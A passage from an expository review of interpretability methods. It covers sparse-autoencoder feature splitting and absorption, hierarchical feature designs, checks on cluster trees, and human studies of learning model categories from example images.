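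When categories differ in size, the same k can also show different levels of the hierarchy for different inputs. At k = 50, a terrier's neighbours are now all terriers. A poodle's neighbours are the 24 other poodles and 26 other dogs, about 17 of them terriers. Someone comparing these lists might conclude that the model has a precise category for terriers and a vague one for poodles, although it represents both in the same way.

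### When a general feature splits

The size of a sparse autoencoder can determine how broad its features are, much as k does for a neighbour list. In feature splitting, a feature that covers a broad category in a small autoencoder is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as a case where the narrower features share almost no inputs and together cover roughly the same inputs as the broad one.

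Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two features that split one category in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. One was active on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that begin with a capital "L". The top examples of either feature would explain it well but would not reveal that the other exists. The researchers don't regard such splits as a serious problem, because both features are easy to identify and the finer distinction is sometimes useful.

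However, splitting is common. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when an autoencoder doubles in size, only a third of the larger one's features represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller one, but more sparsely. So an analyst who finds separate features for commas and question marks can't conclude that the model lacks a general category of punctuation.

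### How absorption removes typical members

A general feature can also be inactive on some inputs in its category because a more specific feature is active on them instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. In the autoencoder they examined most closely, one feature seemed to represent words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on the word "short", but a feature for that word was active.

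The "short" feature had also absorbed the information about the first letter. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for S as the answer to a spelling question far more than switching off any other feature did. The effect vanished once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, so this direction was responsible.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, a general concept was present in 25% of the inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. If each concept adds a direction of length 1 and the two directions are perpendicular, separate features for the two concepts would have an average total activation of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If one feature instead represents the combination, and the general feature switches off when both concepts are present, the total falls to 0.20 + 0.05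 × 1.41 = 0.27. Both solutions rebuild every input perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower total, and the simulated autoencoder did learn this absorption. When the concepts occurred independently, it recovered both correctly.

The specific feature is worthwhile only if its inputs occur often enough. Absorption therefore tends to remove common members from the general category, which are often the ones people consider typical. Bussmann and colleagues show this in a small language model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words, active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was inactive on "Lily", which had its own feature.

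If a "dog" feature is inactive on all retrievers, a list of its top examples can't reveal the gap, because a viewer has no reason to notice that retrievers are missing. Tests that use random inactive inputs may not reveal it either, because few of those inputs contain retrievers, so the description "dog" can still score almost perfectly. The test has to include common members of the supposed category whether or not they activate the feature.

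Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers, and found it more often in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general feature is completely inactive and one specific feature has a much larger effect than any other. The measure also relies on a classifier trained with labels to decide which words start with S. Unnamed categories have no such labels, so an analyst may have to compare a general feature with its counterpart in a smaller autoencoder, as in the "Lily" example.

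The outcome can also go the other way, with the general feature replacing the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this is cheaper. Suppose n specific concepts are present at once, each made up of a shared direction and a part of its own with length α, and the autoencoder pays a penalty λ for every active feature. Using n specific features costs λn. Using only the general feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²n. The general feature is cheaper when

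- λ > α²n / (n − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.33 for four. With only one concept present, no penalty is high enough, because the specific feature costs λ and the general one costs λ plus the error. This may help to explain why specific features win in the spelling experiments, where each token is a single word. The formula leaves out mixtures of general and specific features, which trained autoencoders often use. (Confusingly, Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the loss of the specific features, whereas Chanin and colleagues use it for holes in the general one.)

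### Training features to keep their levels

Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, reduce absorption by changing the training objective. Their autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B was trained to rebuild each input using only its first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, then two larger sets, and finally all 65,536. Suppose a general feature for female words is among the first 2,048 and a feature for "Lily" comes later. If the general feature switched off on "Lily", the smallest set couldn't rebuild that input.

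The table compares it with a standard autoencoder, with an average of 40 active features per token in both.

| | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in the activity explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell substantially with little loss of accuracy, but training took about 50% longer. First letters form an unusually tidy hierarchy, so the rates may differ for categories such as dogs or legal terms.

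In image models, the nested sets seem to correspond to recognisable levels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on photographs of plants and animals in which the sizes of the sets matched the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, the researchers took the 16 images that activated it most strongly and found the lowest level of the biological tree at which each pair belonged to the same group. Features in later sets tended to have more closely related images. But this measure covers only the strongest activations, so it may make some general features look specific.

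Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out what a proper hierarchy of features would require in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* If "tennis racket" is a child of "tennis", then "tennis" should be active whenever "tennis racket" is, usually at least as strongly, and the two activations should rise together. When they tested autoencoders trained on images, they found a reasonable basis for hierarchies but also systematic absorption, including a soft form in which the parent gradually weakens as the child gets stronger, but does not switch off.

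Even soft absorption can keep typical members out of a list of top examples. Sampling across the whole range of activations would recover them, but not in hard absorption, where their activation is zero.

Matching general features to specific ones is a separate difficulty. The usual rule treats a general feature as the parent of a specific one if it is active on nearly all the inputs that activate the specific one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule produces false parents. One feature was active on 20% of all tokens, had no recognisable meaning, and appeared to be the parent of many unrelated features. Another was mainly active on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but its apparent children included a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which the time feature was only weakly active.

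Cao and colleagues added a second condition, that both features must point in a direction similar to that of a linear classifier trained to recognise the child's inputs. This condition rejected the political child and kept two children that did concern time. They also built an autoencoder in which a child can be active only if its parent is. In tests on GPT-2, far more of its pairs met both conditions than those of other autoencoders, and its absorption was about as low as that of Matryoshka autoencoders. However, some pairs in its tree failed the second condition, and many of its features were never active.

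Such designs make the first condition useless as evidence. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a similar autoencoder, in which lower-level features contribute only when their parent is active. Every example of a child feature is then also an example of its parent, even if the encoder being explained has no hierarchy.

### Showing more than one level

Showing several values of k and printing the distances can improve neighbour lists. In the example with 300 photographs, the distance from a terrier jumps from 1.41 to 2 after the 24th neighbour and from 2 to 2.83 after the 99th. A display could show four examples at each distance, so that the viewer sees terriers, then other dogs, then cats and birds. This works better than a single list of 50, because a viewer might stop reading that list before reaching the first poodle.

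Real distances won't have such clean jumps. If each distance varied by about 10% around its typical value, the farthest of the 24 terriers would be at about 1.7 and the nearest of the other dogs at about 1.5, so the jump would become a gradual rise. Hubs can also appear among the nearest neighbors at any k.

Another approach is to build a tree of clusters and choose examples at each level. A program starts with every input in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters until only one remains. For each wide cluster, the display shows one representative of each narrower cluster directly inside it, along with the narrower cluster's number of members. For the 300 photographs, that means three rows of four pictures, and terriers get one picture in the dog row even if most of the dogs are terriers. The analyst still has to decide which levels to give a row, and a tree with many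 branches soon needs more pictures than people will study.

Contrasting examples can settle the level with fewer pictures. The table shows which of the three categories each display allows.

| Display | Terrier | Dog | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten terriers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten terriers, with a cat marked as outside | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ten terriers, with a poodle marked as outside | Yes | No | No |
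| Nine terriers and a poodle, with a cat marked as outside | No | Yes | No |

The contrast has to come from a sister category, because a car marked as outside would rule out none of the three. The analyst also has to take the boundary from the model's groups, since the model's category may include a cat that a person would clearly exclude.

In *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019) built contrasts between categories into a classifier trained with labels. Its "prototypes" are patches of training photographs, and each branching point in a fixed taxonomy has its own set. The patches for "ambulance" only have to distinguish ambulances from pickups and sports cars, because other patches have already distinguished vehicles from animals. The classifier can therefore give separate explanations for classifying a photograph as an animal, as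 a primate and as a capuchin monkey. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same kind.

An unsupervised encoder comes without a taxonomy. A cluster tree could serve as one, but training a classifier on that tree would create a new model, and its patches might not reflect how the original encoder forms its groups. The same objection applies to *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), which arranges such patches in a decision tree and needs only a tenth as many as an earlier method without a tree. Explanations of an encoder can still adopt the idea of choosing different examples for each branching point, according to what separates the groups there.

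### Checking that the tree is really there

Clustering programs of this kind always produce a tree. With 300 photographs, the program joins clusters 299 times. In the idealised example, 288 of these steps join photographs from the same subordinate category, where all the distances are equal, so their order is arbitrary. Only the other 11 steps reflect the hierarchy. Nine join kinds of the same animal, and two join different animals.

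Satisfying the rule for ultrametric trees isn't enough to show that a category has levels either. A category whose members differ from their average in perpendicular directions has no levels, but all its members are equally far apart, so any three of them satisfy the rule. The analyst also has to find clearly separate distances, such as 1.41, 2 and 2.83. Grandien and colleagues mention a common measure for cluster trees, the cophenetic correlation, which compares the distance between each pair of inputs with the height at which the tree joins them. It is close to 1 for a good hierarchy, but also for two compact, well-separated groups that contain no smaller groups.

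A better check is to compare the tree with trees built from data that have no groups. The analyst can generate 300 random points from a single bell-shaped cloud whose average and variation in each direction match those of the real embeddings, cluster them the same way, and repeat this many times. If the real tree has larger gaps between its levels than nearly all the artificial ones, the clustering program alone can't account for the gaps. Repeating the analysis on a different half of the photographs is also useful, but it tests only whether the tree is stable, and a program may cut a continuous cloud in roughly the same place each time.

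For categories that already have names, shuffling the members provides a similar check. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues took families of words from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and measured how well an autoencoder's features matched each family's general direction compared with its members' own directions. On families they had not used to design the measure, the results followed the order their theory predicts, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers of a small language model. None of 500 random regroupings of the words produced a result as strong. But the random groups could also differ from the real families in word frequency or other ways, so hierarchy may not be the only reason the real families gave a stronger result.

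Even real groups may not form a tree, because two groupings can cut across each other. Corter and Tversky asked 39 people to rate the similarity of nine cartoon faces, which combined three head shapes with three expressions. People found two faces similar if they had the same shape or the same expression. A tree fitted to the ratings grouped the faces by shape, so it could not represent the expressions, and it explained only 58% of the variance. An extended tree, which marks features that recur on different branches, explained 99% with the same number of adjustable values.

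A test on four items at a time can detect such a failure. Four items can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of the distances within its two pairs. In any tree, even one that breaks the ultrametric rule, the two largest sums are equal. For the smiling and neutral faces with top-heavy and bottom-heavy heads, subtracting each average rating from 9 gives a distance.

| How the four faces are paired | Sum of the two distances |
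|---|---|
| Same shape | 1.77 + 2.21 = 3.98 |
| Same expression | 2.69 + 2.97 = 5.66 |
| Neither the same | 5.51 + 5.36 = 10.87 |

The two largest sums are 5.66 and 10.87, so no tree can fit these faces well. For two terriers and two poodles from the idealised example, the sums are 2.83, 4 and 4, and the two largest are equal, as a tree requires.

The main division can also depend on the measure of similarity. When Corter and Tversky instead counted how often people confused the faces while learning their names, the resulting tree grouped the faces by expression first. An encoder that represents both the animal and the background could produce a tree of animals at one layer and a tree of backgrounds at another. If the four-item test fails for many sets of inputs, a grid is a better display than a tree, with animals in rows, backgrounds in columns, and a few real photographs in each cell.

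## What people learn from the examples

The hidden-input test measures whether people who have seen the examples can predict which new inputs the model puts in a category. It does not measure whether they like or trust the explanation. In the recipe experiment with the Bayesian Case Model, people did much better with representative recipes but expressed no clear preference for them.

Most tests of what people learn from examples use a forced choice. A participant sees examples of a category and then two new inputs, and picks the one that belongs. Guessing gives 50% on average, but a much higher score doesn't always mean that the examples helped. The wrong option, or distractor, may be so different from the examples that almost any idea of the category rules it out, or people may tend to pick the right option without seeing any examples. The correct answer also has to come from the model,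 not from human labels.

### Clusters that nobody named

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) tested people on the categories of two self-supervised models, SeLa and MoCo. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection whose 1,000 labels neither model used. SeLa sorts photographs into 3,000 clusters as part of its training. MoCo produces only embeddings, so the researchers grouped these into 3,000 clusters with k-means. Participants saw ten random photographs from a cluster and chose which of two new photographs fitted them better.

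The researchers grouped the clusters by purity, which measures how far a cluster's photographs share one ImageNet label:

- purity = 1 − H / log 1,000,

where H is the entropy of the labels in the cluster. Purity is 1 if every photograph has the same label, and about 0.5 if the photographs are evenly split between 32 labels. Each percentage in the table comes from 600 answers about ten clusters. The random distractors could come from any other cluster, and the similar ones came from the cluster with the closest average embedding.

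| Purity | SeLa, random distractor | SeLa, similar distractor | MoCo, random distractor | MoCo, similar distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 98.0% | 65.3% | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

People scored 99.0% on 20 of ImageNet's own classes when the distractors were random. They did almost as well on clusters with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6, which are as mixed as clusters split evenly among 16 to 32 labels. These clusters would have scored poorly if checked against the labels, but people could recognise new members from ten photographs.

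People's scores with similar distractors show how little they had learned about the boundaries between clusters. Both models made three times as many clusters as ImageNet has labels, so they often divided a class. SeLa, for example, had separate clusters for beach and indoor volleyball. A viewer who took ten pictures of beach volleyball to mean "volleyball" could rule out nearly every random distractor but would have to guess when the distractor showed an indoor game. If people either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 74.8% means they knew it about half the time, and 55.3% about a tenth of the time.

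Laina and colleagues also replaced the ten photographs with a short description of the cluster. People wrote some of the descriptions, and a program produced others. The program captioned every photograph in the cluster, then picked the caption that was closest on average to the cluster's other captions, like a medoid, and also farthest from the captions of other clusters.

Photographs usually worked slightly better than descriptions. For ImageNet's classes, people scored 95.6% with the name alone. But for SeLa's least pure clusters, they scored 84.2% with a human-written description and 71.8% with the photographs. Many low-purity clusters consist of blurry or grainy images, and "low quality photo" conveys that better than ten bad photographs of different things, because a viewer may look for an object they share. For MoCo's least pure clusters, people scored higher with the photographs (89.8%)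 than with the description (78.3%).

Every display of photographs used random members, so the experiment doesn't show whether medoids or other selected examples would have taught people more.

### Natural examples and synthetic images

Similar experiments have tested what people learn about single units of a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used Inception V1, a network trained with labels on ImageNet. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In other trials, the examples were synthetic images, which a program makes by starting from noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise or lower the unit's activation.

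The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with natural photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% with neither. Their correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about such networks did no better than those who didn't. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image.

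The advantage of photographs is surprising, because synthetic images are supposed to isolate what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most will mostly show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky matter. But a viewer who wrongly concluded that the unit responds to birds would still nearly always choose correctly in this test, because the new photographs were also among those with the highest and lowest activations.

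Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested for that mistake in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, again with Inception V1. Participants saw nine reference images and then two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so they needed some idea of which part mattered.

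Participants' accuracy was 66% to 67% with photographs and other alternatives, about the same with synthetic images, and 60% with no reference images. The examples added only six or seven points, although a comparison with chance (50%) would have suggested a much larger gain. People can do fairly well without examples because covering the main object often lowers a unit's activation, and always choosing the image with that object uncovered scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so careless answers don't explain the small gain.

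*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a later experiment that closely followed this design, using units from the networks' output layers. This time, people did not do significantly better with the standard synthetic images than in the control condition.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, again used the choice between two whole photographs, this time to compare nine networks. Seven had learned from labels, and two were versions of CLIP, which learns from captions. With natural examples, people scored about 80% on every network. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than Inception V1, then almost a decade old.

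For two of the networks, the researchers also made the task harder by choosing less extreme new photographs while keeping the same reference images. Moving from the very top of the ranking to the 99th percentile lowered accuracy sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one.

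Zimmermann and colleagues consider the harder version fair because the activations form a single smooth peak, so the less extreme photographs should belong to the same kind of behaviour as the top ones. But a feature that responds strongly to nuclear weapons and weakly to other conflicts could also have a single peak, so people may have failed to learn from the examples, or the examples may have shown only part of the category. Either way, the top examples were a poor guide to the rest of the unit's activations.

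The images that activate a unit least can also inflate the score. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a trial in which these images make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, so a participant can reject the new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit does respond to. To check for this, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones that reveal almost nothing about the feature. If the task measures only how well people understand the feature, accuracy should fall to 50%. Any test of a display that includes counterexamples needs such a control.

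### Selected examples against random ones

Researchers have rarely tested whether carefully selected examples teach people more than random ones. MMD-critic's pilot was too small to answer this question. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) ran a larger experiment on an ImageNet classifier trained with labels. Participants saw six photographs for each of six classes and had to decide which class a new photograph came from. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

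They compared randomly chosen photographs with photographs selected by three methods. The first was MMD-critic. In the second, representatives were photographs that the classifier labelled with high confidence, and criticisms were those it labelled with low confidence. The third, their own, changes a photograph in tiny steps designed to make the classifier get it wrong. Photographs that the classifier still gets right after ten steps become representatives, and those it gets wrong after one become criticisms.

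| Selection method | Six representatives | Three representatives and three criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% |
| Classifier's confidence | 52.4% | 49.4% |

MMD-critic beat random photographs, which scored 49.8%, by 3.4 points without criticisms and by less than 1 point with criticisms. The reported standard deviation of each score is about 3.2 points, roughly the standard error expected from 1,600 answers split between seven conditions. If it is a standard error, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and even the best method's lead of 7.3 points could be due to chance. Adding criticisms lowered the score for two of the three methods, although Stock and Cisse write that it always helps.

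The correct answer was the photograph's class in the data set, whatever the classifier had predicted, so a participant who already knew the classes could do well without learning anything about the classifier. This makes the low scores hard to explain, because people reached 99.0% on ImageNet classes in the experiment by Laina and colleagues. Choosing between six classes is harder than choosing between two photographs, but not by enough to explain the gap. The six classes may have resembled one another, or some participants may have answered carelessly.

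The selected photographs were still useful for finding a bias. Of the training photographs labelled "basketball", about 53% showed at least one black person and 55% at least one white person. Among the representatives chosen by the new method, the figures were 78% and 44%, and among the criticisms they were about 20% and 90%. These differences suggested that skin colour might affect the classifier's use of the label. To test this, the researchers found pairs of similar photographs on the internet that differed mainly in people's skin colour. In the pairs they show, the classifier labelled only the photographs of black people as basketball.

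### Teaching a simulated learner

All the selection methods so far ignore what the viewer already believes. Bayesian teaching instead chooses the examples most likely to lead a particular learner to the model's answer. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used it to explain ResNet-50, a network trained with labels. Let d* be the photograph to explain and y* the category that the network chose for it. The probability of selecting a set of examples is then

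- P(examples | y*, d*) ∝ f(y* | d*, examples),

where f is the probability that a simulated learner gives the answer y* after training on those examples. If three possible sets lead the learner to y* with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the method selects them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The simulated learner was itself a ResNet-50 with a different last layer.

Participants saw a photograph and two categories, such as barn and flagpole, and predicted which one the network had chosen. One group saw only this, while another also saw two selected examples of each category and saliency maps of all the images.

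| Correct predictions | Photograph only | With examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All trials | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the network would classify things as they did. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection. It was stronger for familiar categories, where people were better at predicting the network's correct answers but worse at predicting its mistakes. The explanation made people more willing to expect mistakes.

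The overall gain of 5 points depends on the choice of photographs, because the network had misclassified two thirds of them. If it had misclassified only one fifth and the accuracies in the first two rows had stayed the same, people would have scored 74.7% without the explanation and 71.9% with it.

Overall, adding examples made no significant difference, whether the network was right or wrong. The saliency maps produced the improvement on the network's mistakes. Examples selected by Bayesian teaching worked better than random ones when the network was right, but in those cases its answer was also the true category, so people may just have become better at recognising that category, particularly if it was unfamiliar. In a separate study, participants slightly preferred the selected examples to random ones, but that preference can't show whether people learned about the network or only about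 the category.

An analyst could adapt the method to an unsupervised encoder by replacing the network's answer with a cluster. The simulated learner then needs to compare images as people do. If the analyst used the encoder's own embeddings for this comparison, they would be assuming that people already see the similarities the examples are supposed to teach.

Belief projection is also a problem when nobody has named the categories. If a cluster consists of woodland photographs that nearly all include deer, a viewer will probably assume the category is "deer" and still choose correctly when the distractor is a car. A better question would offer a deer on a beach and a wood without deer, provided that the encoder puts only the wood in the cluster. Like the network's mistakes in this experiment, such questions present cases where the viewer's expectations differ from what the model does.

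### Testing averages and nested categories

Recent human studies have begun to examine sparse autoencoders. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested two features of an autoencoder trained on the activations of DINO, a self-supervised image model, for photographs of birds. The study began with 21 participants, who saw five top images for each feature with the active patches marked. They then predicted how active the feature would be in each of 16 patches of ten other images, five with strong activations and five random. This is harder than choosing a whole image, and a viewer who expected every feature to be about birds would do badly, because one feature responded to bare branches and the other to water. But two features can't represent the thousands in an autoencoder, and even these two took people 25 minutes on average.

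Other evaluations don't ask people to predict anything, or don't use people. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* describes two-hour sessions in which participants explored features freely. Such sessions can show how people use a tool but not whether their conclusions are right. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a model receives a description of a feature and chooses which of two images activates that feature more strongly.

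None of these studies directly tests what people learn about categories organised around an average or categories that contain others. The similar distractors in the experiment by Laina and colleagues come closest to testing the latter, but they come from the cluster with the closest average, which isn't necessarily part of the same wider category. They also can't show whether a viewer has understood a category too narrowly. For example, the model's category might be "dog" while the display shows only terriers. The table gives the likely answers of three viewers who interpret this display differently.

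| What the viewer thinks the category is | Which belongs, a poodle or a car? | Does this poodle belong? | Does this cat belong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terriers | The poodle | No | No |
| Dogs | The poodle | Yes | No |
| Animals | The poodle | Yes | Yes |

All three viewers pass the forced choice, because a poodle looks more like a terrier than a car does. The analyst can tell the viewers apart by asking about one photograph at a time. Some people say "yes" more readily than others, so the analyst should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected photographs separately.

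The existing evidence that people learn a cluster's average is less direct than it looks. MoCo's clusters came from k-means, which assigns each photograph to the cluster with the nearest average. But participants could have chosen correctly by finding the closest match among the ten photographs, without learning the average. A better test would use new inputs whose closest displayed example belongs to one cluster and whose closest average belongs to another. If people assign these inputs to the cluster with the closest average more often than people who saw no examples do, they have probably learned something about what its members have in common.
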